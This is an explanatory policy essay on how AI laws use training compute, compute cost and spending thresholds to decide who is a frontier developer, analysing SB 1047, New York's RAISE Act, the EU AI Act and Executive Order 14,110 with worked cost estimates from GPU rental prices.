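# Training Cost, Revenue and Compute as Tests of Who Is a Frontier AI Developer

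## How a law decides who counts as a frontier developer

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A small number of companies train them, at great expense, and since 2023 governments in the United States and Europe have written rules specifically for those companies. These rules require them to notify a regulator, test a model for dangerous abilities, guard it against theft or report serious incidents. Each rule has to define whom it binds. A list of company names would go out of date when a new company entered the field, so lawmakers have mostly chosen something they can count and set a threshold for it. The developers above the threshold at a given time are the covered group.

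### Tests on the model, tests on the company

Some thresholds apply to a model, and whoever trains a model above the threshold takes on the law's duties. A compute threshold is a fixed amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one operation on numbers with decimals. A cost threshold is a dollar figure for the compute used to train one model or several.

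Other thresholds are based on the company's revenue or spending. A revenue threshold counts its yearly gross revenue from all its business, including business unrelated to AI. A spending threshold counts what it spends in a year on AI research and development, or on compute.

The training compute of a finished model never changes, so a developer that has crossed a compute threshold stays above it unless the threshold changes. Revenue and spending change every year, so a company can move in and out of the covered group without changing its models. Training cost depends on both the model and the price of computing, so the same training run can fall below a cost threshold one year and above it the next.

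A compute threshold doesn't account for the developer's size, so it applies equally to a twelve-person start-up and a trillion-dollar company if both train a model of the same size. A revenue threshold, used alone, would cover large companies that don't develop frontier AI, such as supermarkets and oil companies.

Laws therefore often combine tests, and whether they use "and" or "or" matters as much as the numbers. Suppose a law sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and a revenue threshold of $1 billion. A start-up with no revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and a bank with revenue of $20 billion trains only a small fraud-detection model. The law covers neither firm if it requires both tests ("and"), but covers both firms if one test is enough ("or"). Adding a test with "and" never enlarges the covered group, and adding one with "or" never shrinks it. California's SB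 1047, for instance, used "and" to add a $100 million cost test to a compute threshold.

Toner and Fist, who ran a series of workshops on the definition of frontier AI in 2023, described two approaches a legislature can take. It can start with a narrow test, such as a very high compute threshold, and add criteria that cover more models. Or it can cover many companies at first and exempt those that meet certain conditions. Their example of the second approach was American copyright law, which exposes many online companies to liability but protects those that run a proper system for taking down infringing material. The additional criteria discussed at the workshops included scores on specific tests of ability, the number of people who use a model, and the money or energy used to develop it.

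### Why lawmakers began with training compute

Regulators would ideally sort models by how dangerous they are, but nobody can yet measure danger well. Tests of a model's abilities come closer than compute does. However, Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that evaluators struggle to prove that a model lacks an ability, that companies can choose tests that make their models look good, and that nobody can run the tests until the model exists.

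Training compute does better on all of these points. A developer can calculate it in advance from the model's design and the amount of training data, and has to do so anyway because a large run ties up tens of thousands of chips. Outsiders can check the figure afterwards. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues note in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and a record of chip-hours is most of what an inspector needs to reconstruct the total. The inspector does not have to see the training data or the model's design.

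Training compute is useful as a test only because it is related to what models can do. Researchers have found in experiments that as training compute goes up, a model's prediction error goes down along a fairly smooth curve, a pattern known as a scaling law. Lower error has tended to bring greater ability, and greater ability brings more scope for harm. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because compute correlates imperfectly with error, as does error with ability and ability with risk. Some specialised biology models, for example, need little compute but may still be dangerous. Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and that most decisions about safety measures should depend on what that examination finds.

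Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold is fairly hard to evade, since a developer that cuts compute without better methods ends up with a worse model. Toner and Fist expected more evasion. American banks must report transactions above $10,000, and people have responded by splitting large transfers into small ones; strict duties above a compute threshold would likewise reward creative accounting. Pistillo and colleagues mention one version of this, in which a developer trains several models below the threshold and combines them. These views are compatible because it is much easier to dispute which operations count than to train a comparable model with fewer of them.

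Which compute should count toward the total is open to argument. A recital in the EU's AI Act (explanatory text that accompanies the articles) includes the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because later stages usually took about 1% as much compute as that run. Their figure dates from 2024, and the choice matters more for any developer that has since moved a larger share of its compute into the later stages.

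Heim and Koessler's last reason for using compute is that it tracks cost. Only rich organisations can afford an enormous training run, so a high compute threshold exempts universities and small firms without mentioning money. In that sense, the early compute thresholds were already indirect financial tests.

### The first two lines

President Biden's Executive Order 14,110, of October 2023, contained the first compute threshold in force anywhere. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with more than 10^23 operations if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, their safety test results and how they protected the trained model against theft. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

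The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, set a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more computation than this has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

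The tenfold difference between the two thresholds mattered a great deal at the time. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but about a fifth of the American one. The Act covered the leading models already on the market, while the order was aimed at models that did not yet exist.

The EU's threshold is also flexible. A developer above it can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, including its capabilities. The Commission can also change the threshold. The American states that legislated later returned to the higher figure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 and lack the EU's explicit power to designate models by their abilities (Sexton, 2026, *What Are Frontier AI Models?*).

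### From operations to dollars

To compare a compute line with a money line, one has to convert operations into dollars. The conversion takes two steps:

- chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600)
- cost = chip-hours × hourly price

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform in a second under ideal conditions. Real training runs fall well short of it because chips wait for data and for one another. The second term accounts for this shortfall. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

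A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. This assumes that each chip has a peak of about 989 trillion operations a second and that the developer achieves 40% of it, or about 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour. Roughly 30,000 chips working day and night would finish the run in 98 days.

The price per chip-hour is harder to determine. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The run costs about $190 million at the first price and about $250 million at the second. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reported that Nebius, which rents out AI chips, raised its list price for an H100 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October. Few developers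 would pay that for a run of this size, because customers who reserve large clusters for months can get discounts, according to Gopal and Jayaprakash's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*.

The cost of 10^26 operations depends about as much on the share of peak speed as on the price. The table gives this cost in millions of dollars. Its lowest price, $1.80, is the one Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024.

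| Price per chip-hour | 30% of peak | 40% of peak | 50% of peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1.80 | 169 | 126 | 101 |
| $2.74 | 257 | 192 | 154 |
| $3.53 | 330 | 248 | 198 |
| $4.50 | 421 | 316 | 253 |

Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost only $70 million. They called their price of $1.80 per chip-hour "rather optimistic", but it explains only part of the gap between the two estimates. At that price, $70 million buys about 39 million chip-hours, and each chip would have to sustain about 72% of the peak speed assumed here to finish in that time. Two competent estimates of the same run can thus differ by a factor of three, which is a problem for any law that bases a company's duties on the result.

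All these figures leave out salaries and any computing beyond the main run. Pistillo and colleagues report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the cost of developing GPT-4 at "much more" than $100 million. The formula gives about $40 million for GPT-4's estimated compute at the October transaction price. The comparison is rough because the formula covers one run on a newer chip, while Altman was speaking of the whole development. Still, a statute that uses the word "cost" has to define which of these sums it means.

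### What happens when compute gets cheaper

A compute threshold stays fixed while the price of computation falls. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that operations per dollar double about every two years for chips used in machine learning. A training run that only the largest companies can afford today therefore comes within reach of mid-sized firms and later small ones, so a threshold meant to exempt small firms gradually stops doing so. This is the main reason for adding a test based on money. Pistillo and colleagues suggest keeping the compute threshold and supplementing it with the cost of compute or of development.

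Renting an H100 cost 35% more in September 2026 than in January, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The rental price of one chip only roughly tracks the price of an operation, because newer chips perform more operations in an hour, and one year of shortage does not end the long-term fall in prices. Still, the increase means that the number of developers the law covers may not grow at a steady pace.

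A serious objection to using a money test to adjust for falling compute prices is that cheaper hardware changes who can train a model with 10^26 operations, but not what the model can do. If such a model warranted a regulator's attention when a large company trained it, it warrants the same attention when a start-up does. Heim and Koessler accept that a regulator might raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable, but add that society then bears more risk.

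Better training methods make the problem worse because they reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. That is a reason to lower the compute threshold, but a lower threshold covers even more small developers, which is a reason to raise it. No single threshold resolves both concerns. This conflict reflects a distinction Toner and Fist drew between two meanings of "frontier": the most advanced models at any moment, which can remain a small group indefinitely, or every model above some level of danger, a group that grows as the technology spreads. A fixed compute threshold identifies the first group reasonably well when it is set, but after some years the models it covers are closer to the second.

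Several parties want the covered group to stay small. Regulators have limited staff, and each additional developer means more reports to read and more claims to check. Toner and Fist listed the agencies' lack of capacity on AI among the obstacles to ambitious rules. Start-ups and academics want to avoid compliance work that a large company can assign to a department. Toner and Fist also warned that powerful incumbents might capture the regulator, and that danger remains if the regulator deals only with incumbents.

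Others want few organisations to build dangerous models at all. Pistillo and colleagues describe proposals for a second, higher compute threshold, above which only a multinational consortium that works on safety could train a model.

A test based on money doesn't limit how many firms can build frontier models. If a legislature adds a revenue threshold and the number of covered developers falls from twelve to five, the other seven go on training the same models with fewer legal duties. The number of firms the law covers can shrink even as more firms become able to build such models.

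## California's SB 1047: a $100 million training cost on top of 10^26 operations

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, passed both houses of the California legislature in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Its main duties would have applied to anyone who trained a "covered model", a term legislators redefined several times. Before training started, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparably grave harm, and from 2026 it would have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

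### From ability to cost

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the bill as it stood in March, describes two ways for a model to fall under the bill. A model would qualify if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it, or if people would reasonably expect it to perform about as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with that much compute. The second test would cover models that fell below the compute threshold because of better training methods.

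The draft compared a model's performance with what 10^26 operations achieved "in 2024". Staff described those two words as a leftover from earlier drafting, and Wiener agreed to delete them. But according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a legal analysis of such definitions, they were still there when the Senate passed the bill in May. The words fix the standard at what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024, which models trained with less and less compute can match each year. Deleting them would let the standard rise as methods improve, so the test would cover only developers who are more efficient than their contemporaries.

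Developers would also have had trouble finding a model to compare theirs with. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted in July 2024 that no existing model had reached 10^26 operations. The largest known training run, for Google's Gemini Ultra, had taken an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations.

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1, but critics argued that it would stifle innovation, especially among start-ups, academics and people who work with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Their concern had some basis, because under the ability test the bill could have covered a small laboratory that matched the 2024 level a few years later. In June the Assembly replaced that test with a requirement that the cost of the compute exceed $100 million.

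In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), staff presented the new figure as an answer to the critics and stressed that only a future legislature could change it. The campaign for the bill promised in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that the requirements would reach only "an extremely small set of AI developers".

The change dismayed some supporters. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the newsletter writer thezvi objected most to the replacement of "or" with "and" between the two tests. The old definition would have covered models further and further behind the frontier, as more of them reached the 2024 level. Under the new one, increasingly capable models would escape coverage, because $100 million would buy more compute each year and better methods would get more out of that compute. *Legal Considerations* describes the same reversal more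 neutrally, saying that the May definition guarded against covering too little in future and the final one against covering too much.

Even so, thezvi expected little practical harm, because the leading developers would soon spend far more than $100 million on a run and anyone below that figure would be well behind them. The bill at that time also had an exemption for models clearly behind the most capable ones, so many of the developers excluded by the cost threshold would have had little to do anyway. The Assembly committee removed that exemption the same month, so crossing the threshold then took a developer from none of the bill's main duties to all of them.

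### The final text

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both houses, covered a model if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it and those operations cost more than $100 million. The cost was whatever the developer "reasonably assessed" it to be, using "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training" rather than the price it actually paid. The duties began before training did, so a developer needed to know by then whether the bill covered its model. Fixing the price at the start of training made that possible, because later price changes could not affect the result.

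From January 2026, the $100 million threshold would have risen each year with California's consumer price index. This would have kept it constant relative to consumer prices, but not relative to the price of computing, which changes separately.

The notional cost also determined the maximum fines. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a training run that barely met the $100 million threshold, the maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. Earlier drafts had used the developer's own cost, excluding labour. Thezvi welcomed the change to market prices because it would prevent "Hollywood Accounting", the film industry's practice of adjusting reported costs to suit the studio.

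The bill needed a separate rule for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, because otherwise a company that published a model could have been responsible for whatever others later built on it. In early June the Assembly set the threshold at 25% of the original model's training compute, and anyone who added more than that took over responsibility for the result. This worked only if the original developer disclosed how much compute it had used. The committee then replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, and by August the text also required a cost above $10 million. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, anyone who spent less than that on fine-tuning had no obligations under the bill.

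The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning would rarely have affected who counted as a developer. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed takes about 21 million hours to perform 3 × 10^25 operations, so the cost falls below $10 million only if the chip rents for less than 47 cents an hour. At the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 an hour, that much fine-tuning costs about $58 million.

The figure did matter in another clause, apparently by accident. The original developer's duties extended to "covered model derivatives", which included copies with a limited amount of fine-tuning. In the final text, such a copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. The June text had no cost condition in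 this clause, so it didn't have this gap. The excluded copies could still be harmful, because light fine-tuning can be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Government Operations Agency was to revise both compute figures, with the approval of a new nine-member board. The agency had to consider which models had proved likely to cause critical harm, what thresholds federal rules used, and what industry, academics and open-source developers thought. It had no power over the dollar figures, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech noted.

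The $100 million cost test limited how far the agency could widen the bill's coverage by lowering the compute threshold. Suppose the agency had concluded that better methods made models dangerous at 10^25 operations, and had lowered the threshold to match. A run of that size costs about $19 million at $2.74 an hour, so the bill still would not have covered it. At that price, a run must use about 5.2 × 10^25 operations before it costs more than $100 million. The agency could have raised the compute threshold by any amount, but lowering it by more than about half would have had no further effect.

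### Which test decides

The bill calculates cost by multiplying the operations by a market price. Its cost threshold is therefore really a second compute threshold, which moves as the price of computing changes, and a model has to exceed whichever of the two is higher:

- threshold in operations = the larger of 10^26 and ($100 million ÷ price per operation)

The cost and compute thresholds coincide when 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, or $1 per 10^18 operations. An H100 at 40% of peak performs about 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the break-even rental price for that chip is $1.42 an hour. Above that price, any run of more than 10^26 operations also costs more than $100 million, so the compute threshold alone determines whether the bill applies. The cost threshold matters only when the chip rents for less. At 71 cents an hour, half the break-even price, $100 million buys 2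 × 10^26 operations, so a developer could use twice the compute threshold without being subject to the bill.

Opinions differed in 2024 about whether 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations* held that they did, so the new test changed nothing in the short term. Thezvi thought the cost would probably drop below $100 million that year, based on a rough calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Clark had arrived at $70 million, or $110 million with Nvidia's older A100 chips.

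Clark's figures look too low. In September 2024 a server with eight A100s rented for about $10 an hour in the United States, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in TweakTown's *China has 'renting services' for NVIDIA AI GPUs*. At that price, or $1.25 per chip-hour, $110 million buys 88 million chip-hours. To perform 10^26 operations in that time, every A100 would have to run at almost exactly its full rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second throughout. At 40% of that speed, the run would cost about $280 million. The $70 million figure, which matches Heim and Koessler's estimate, would also require an implausibly high share of peak speed at 2024 prices. *Legal Considerations* was probably right that the cost test made no difference when the Assembly added it.

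### Prices since 2024

Prices then fell, as supporters of the old definition had feared. A one-year H100 contract reached a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. Then demand for running AI models outgrew the supply of chips, and by March 2026 the same contract cost $2.35 an hour. Some customers were renewing at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, though most people had expected the hardware to lose value steadily.

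*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks advertised prices over a longer period, but for a group of chips that includes some weaker than the H100. The median price rose from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. This 19% increase is approximate because the listings behind the median change from month to month, but the index shows no sign of the steep fall that would have made the cost test decisive.

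For each H100 price, the table gives the share of peak speed at which a run of 10^26 operations would cost exactly $100 million. A developer that achieves a higher share could exceed 10^26 operations and still be exempt. Heim and Koessler assumed the 2024 price, and EconoTimes reported the two October 2026 prices.

| Price | Dollars per H100-hour | Share of peak at which 10^26 operations cost $100 million |
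| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed price, 2024 | 1.80 | 51% |
| One-year contracts, October 2025 | 1.70 | 48% |
| One-year contracts, March 2026 | 2.35 | 66% |
| Transactions, October 2026 | 2.74 | 77% |
| Advertised median, October 2026 | 3.53 | 99% |

A well-run training run might achieve 30% to 50% utilization. In October 2025 a very efficient developer could just have kept the cost below $100 million, but a year later that was no longer possible at either price. If the bill had become law, its cost test would have come close to mattering for only a few months.

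Using newer chips does not change the cost much. UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on figures from the data company Silicon Data, puts the rental price of Nvidia's B200 at $5.50 to $5.80 an hour in August 2026, when the H100 cost nearly $3. The B200 is rated at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that rate, 10^26 operations cost between $170 million and $180 million, compared with about $210 million on the H100.

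The number format matters more. All these figures assume that the chip works with 16-bit numbers. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations a second with less precise 8-bit numbers, and the bill counted operations in both formats equally. A developer that trained in 8-bit format and still achieved 40% of the higher peak, which is difficult, would have a break-even price of about $2.85 an hour. At the October 2026 transaction price, its run of 10^26 operations would cost $96 million, so the bill would not have covered it. The same number of operations in 16-bit format on the same chips would cost $192 million, and the developer would have been covered.

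### Whose price

The phrase "average market prices of cloud compute" does not specify a chip, a rental length or a country. In July 2026, an H100 cost between $1.38 and $12.29 an hour depending on the provider, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). A run of 10^26 operations would therefore have cost between $97 million and $863 million. No developer could reasonably call either extreme an average, but an average of advertised prices and an average of actual transactions are both defensible. In October 2026, the average advertised price was 29% higher than the average transaction price.

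The choice of average affects whether a model is covered only when prices put a run of 10^26 operations close to $100 million. For most of the period since 2024, every plausible average has put such a run above that amount, so a developer could not have avoided coverage by choosing the lowest. The maximum fine, however, was proportional to the estimated cost, so a higher average would have raised it at any price.

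A developer's own cost can be far from any of these prices. Some companies own their chips, and SemiAnalysis reports that the large AI laboratories mostly rent for four or five years at a time on privately negotiated terms. The bill ignored these differences. This had the advantage that two companies starting the same run on the same day would get the same cost figure, and neither could lower it by moving expenses to a subsidiary. The disadvantage is that the threshold depends on prices in a market where the developers it is meant for buy little of their computing power. Prices for short contracts react most to shortages, and advertised prices often change only after contract prices have.

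A published price benchmark would settle some of the argument. S&P Global Energy has introduced daily price assessments for the H100 and three newer Nvidia chips, but they cover on-demand and interruptible rentals, which a company planning a training run of several months would not normally want.

The bill required only developers of covered models to hire an outside auditor, so a company that estimated its run at $99 million would not have needed one to check that figure. Operators of large computing clusters did have to assess whether a customer using enough compute to train a covered model intended to do so. This gave some protection for runs on rented chips, but not for those in a company's own data centre. Otherwise, the Attorney General would have had to find out about the run and argue that the developer's estimate had been unreasonable.

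### Which operations count

Training cost depended on the amount of computing power as well as its price. The bill counted the computing power a developer used to train a model but didn't define what that included. The agency's listed powers over the definition only let it change the two compute figures. This was a general problem because there was no standard method for counting operations or costs.

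The best-known attempt at a standard for measuring training compute is the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. It accepts two methods. A developer can calculate the operations from the model's design, or multiply the time its chips were in use by their peak speed. The second method is much cruder: for a run at 40% of peak speed, it gives 2.5 times the true total, so a run of 4 × 10^25 operations would appear to reach 10^26. The Forum suggests using it mainly for a first estimate and using the more precise method for runs close to a threshold.

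Several of the Forum's other recommendations lower the total. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. The Forum leaves out these repeated operations because recalculating results for the whole model adds about a third to the operations without improving the model's ability. It would also accept approximations that change the total by less than 5%, and it would not add together separately trained models that work as one system, such as a chatbot and its safety filter. The Forum chose a stricter rule for number formats, counting an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one even though the 8-bit operation takes less work.

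Whether to count failed runs is more contentious. The Forum would exclude versions of a model that the developer abandons, because nothing from them goes directly into the final one. But the final run may succeed only because a failed one showed the developer what to avoid. On the other hand, counting failed runs could put a small company that failed twice above the threshold with a fairly modest model.

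Training compute should exclude abandoned runs and recomputation when it is used to measure what a model can do, but include them when it is used to test how much money a developer has, since the developer paid for them. SB 1047 applied its cost test to the same operations as its compute test, so one way of counting had to serve both purposes.

The Forum offers no specific rule for synthetic data or reinforcement learning. Synthetic data is text that one model writes for another to learn from. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, and it is debatable whether that counts as training or as use of the model. According to Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies*, the main training run accounted for 90% to 99%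 of the total computing when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely much more on these other methods, which regulatory frameworks often leave out.

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for its main run, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 10^25 to generate synthetic data, after abandoning an earlier version that took 2 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, which is below the 10^26 threshold. Adding reinforcement learning brings the total to 9.5 × 10^25, which is still below it. Adding synthetic data, which the explanatory text of the EU's Act includes, brings it to 1.05 × 10^26, and adding the abandoned version brings it to 1.25 × 10^26. These last two totals would cost about $200 million and $240 million at October 2026 prices. Both are well above $100 million, so whether SB 1047 covered this developer would depend only on which operations counted.

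### The veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), dated 29 September, Newsom questioned whether a law should rely on the cost and number of computations at all, rather than on a system's actual risks. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a system, so a large model would face strict standards even when it performed the most basic functions.

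The point about specialised models has some merit, and the cost test strengthened it. A training run of 10^23 operations, the threshold for biology models in President Biden's executive order, costs about $190,000 at October 2026 prices. The Government Operations Agency could have lowered SB 1047's compute threshold to 10^23, but the bill still would not have covered such a model, because training it would have cost far less than $100 million.

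It is less clear why this was a reason for a veto. Wiener responded that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers, Legal Dive reported. The veto added no rules for small models and blocked the bill's rules for large ones. On regulating by use, thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the rules have to apply when someone develops a system, because nobody can enforce restrictions on how people use it afterwards. That claim is too broad, since governments do regulate the use of AI in particular settings, and Newsom's message mentioned more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks that he had signed in the previous month. It is much more convincing for the harms SB 1047 addressed, because a rule against using a model to help make a biological weapon will not deter someone who wants that help.

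The ability test in the Senate's version would have met part of Newsom's objection, because it covered small models that performed as well as large ones. But it measured general performance and would probably have missed a specialised biology model. The bill no longer contained the test when it reached him, after critics complained that the bill would burden too many developers.

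## New York's RAISE Act as first passed: total compute spending and a rule for distilled models

The year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, New York legislators took up its pairing of 10^26 operations with $100 million and added a test of total compute spending and a rule for distilled models. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which passed both houses on 12 June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, after the legislature had agreed to rewrite it. The original text was due to take effect 90 days later, on 19 March 2026, and Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March, so on paper the first definitions were in force for about a week.

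In the final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model counted as a frontier model in either of two cases:

- its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it, at a compute cost above $100 million; or
- its developer produced it by "knowledge distillation" from a model of the first kind, at a compute cost above $5 million.

The Act imposed duties only on large developers, meaning anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. Universities were exempt when doing academic research. Large developers had to write and publish a safety protocol before deploying a frontier model, withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

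Like SB 1047, the Act measured cost at market prices for cloud compute when training started, but it specified published prices in the United States and counted only the final training run, so abandoned runs didn't add to the cost. It was no clearer than SB 1047 about which operations counted toward the 10^26 threshold.

### Where the $5 million belongs

Law firms describe the $5 million figure in two ways. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, the original Act covered companies whose compute costs exceeded $5 million for one frontier model and $100 million overall. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) and a summary in the National Law Review describe the figure as a minimum cost for distilled models.

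The second account is correct for the law Hochul signed. Cooley's fits the bill as Gounardes introduced it in March 2025. In that New York State Senate print, distilled models had no minimum cost, and a large developer needed at least one frontier model that cost more than $5 million. Cooley also lists a yearly audit and whistleblower protections among the original Act's provisions, but the June text has neither. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also says that an earlier amendment removed the audit. The New York State Senate's 2026 amendment confirms that the June print, "S. 6953-B", became law, because it repeals the article proposed in that print.

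Moving the figure had little effect on which companies were large developers, since both versions required $100 million in total compute spending, but it changed which of their smaller models were covered. The March version counted every distilled copy of a frontier model as a frontier model, however little it cost. The June version excluded copies that cost $5 million or less.

### A running total that counted only frontier models

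SB 1047's cost threshold applied to each training run separately. A firm could spend $60 million on each of several models and never cross it. The RAISE Act used a running total, so the same firm would cross $100 million with its second model. The total also had no time limit, so a developer that crossed the threshold would stay above it even after it stopped training models.

But only spending on frontier models counted toward the total spending threshold. A frontier model that wasn't distilled cost more than $100 million by definition, so a developer met the threshold with its first one. The threshold could therefore matter only for a developer whose frontier models were all distilled.

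Suppose a firm spends $120 million training three models from scratch, at $40 million each. At the October 2026 transaction price and 40% of an H100's peak speed, each run comes to about 2 × 10^25 operations. None of the three is a frontier model, because each falls short of both 10^26 operations and $100 million. The firm's total under the Act is therefore zero, and it has no duties.

If the same firm had distilled all three from frontier models, each would exceed the $5 million minimum and count as a frontier model. The firm's total would then be $120 million, making it a large developer. So the Act could treat two firms with identical spending differently because one of them had distilled its models from someone else's.

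A second firm spends $8 million distilling one frontier model into a smaller one with similar abilities. The smaller model is also a frontier model, so the firm meets the first half of the definition of a large developer, which requires having trained at least one. Its spending falls $92 million short of the threshold in the second half, so it has no duties either. It would have to make 13 such models, for a total of $104 million, before the Act applied to it. Splitting those models among several companies would probably not have helped, because the Act's definition of a "person" included a group acting in concert.

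The March version also required developers to report their total compute spending to the Attorney General every year, and it capped fines at 5% of that total for a first violation and 15% for later ones. Legislators removed the requirement to report the total and replaced the percentages with flat maximums of $10 million and $30 million. This lowered the maximum fine for any developer whose total was above $200 million.

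### What the distillation rule could catch

Distillation lets a developer obtain much of a large model's ability without paying for a large training run. At October 2026 prices, the $8 million model in the example takes about 4 × 10^24 operations, or 4% of the compute threshold. A law that counted only the distilled model's own training would treat it as a minor model, but the RAISE Act took into account the larger model it was distilled from.

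There is a safety reason to cover distilled models. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, warns that they may inherit a frontier system's capabilities, and that an adversary could use those capabilities for military and intelligence purposes. If the original model warrants a safety protocol because of what it can do, a cheaper model that can do the same things warrants one too.

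However, the $100 million total meant that the rule had almost no effect on small firms. A distiller would have had to make at least 20 models just above the $5 million minimum, or fewer, more expensive ones, before it had any duties. The rule mostly affected companies that were already large developers. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that major AI companies routinely distil their own best models into versions that are faster and cheaper to run, such as Google's Gemini Flash series. If such a model cost more than $5 million and came from a frontier model, its developer would have needed a safety protocol for it too. Covering these models is useful because many people may use them, but it is much narrower than covering everyone who copies a frontier model.

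Even at that scale, the rule would have been hard to apply to a company that distilled someone else's model. The source model had to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations and at a cost above $100 million. Outsiders often don't know either figure, and the June text didn't require developers to publish them. It may also be unclear whether distillation took place. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft* distinguishes white-box distillation, which uses the inner workings of the larger model, from black-box distillation, which needs only its answers to a set of questions. Anyone with paid access to a chatbot can collect answers, and the distilled model doesn't come with a record of where its training data came from.

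The Chinese company DeepSeek illustrates both problems. PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* recounts that in 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Proof of distillation alone would not have made DeepSeek's model a frontier model under the RAISE Act, because the source model had to be one too. If the source was GPT-4, the distilled model would not have qualified, since GPT-4's estimated training compute was well below 10^26 operations.

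The Act's definition of distillation covered "any supervised learning technique" that used a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". It named no benchmark or margin for similarity. If the smaller model matched the larger one at programming but did far worse at chemistry, the Act gave no way to decide whether that was similar enough. SB 1047's early ability test was also vague, but it at least referred to common benchmarks.

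Read literally, the wording also left some distilled models outside the rule. The student had to be "smaller" than its teacher, so a student of the same size was not covered. Reinforcement learning, in which the larger model might grade the student's attempts, is not usually classed as supervised learning. A model distilled from another distilled model also fell outside the rule, because the source had to be a frontier model of the first kind.

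It was also unclear which costs counted toward the $5 million minimum. The minimum covered compute for the final training run, which probably excluded fees for the teacher model's answers. If so, a firm that paid $6 million for answers and $4 million for training would have stayed below the minimum.

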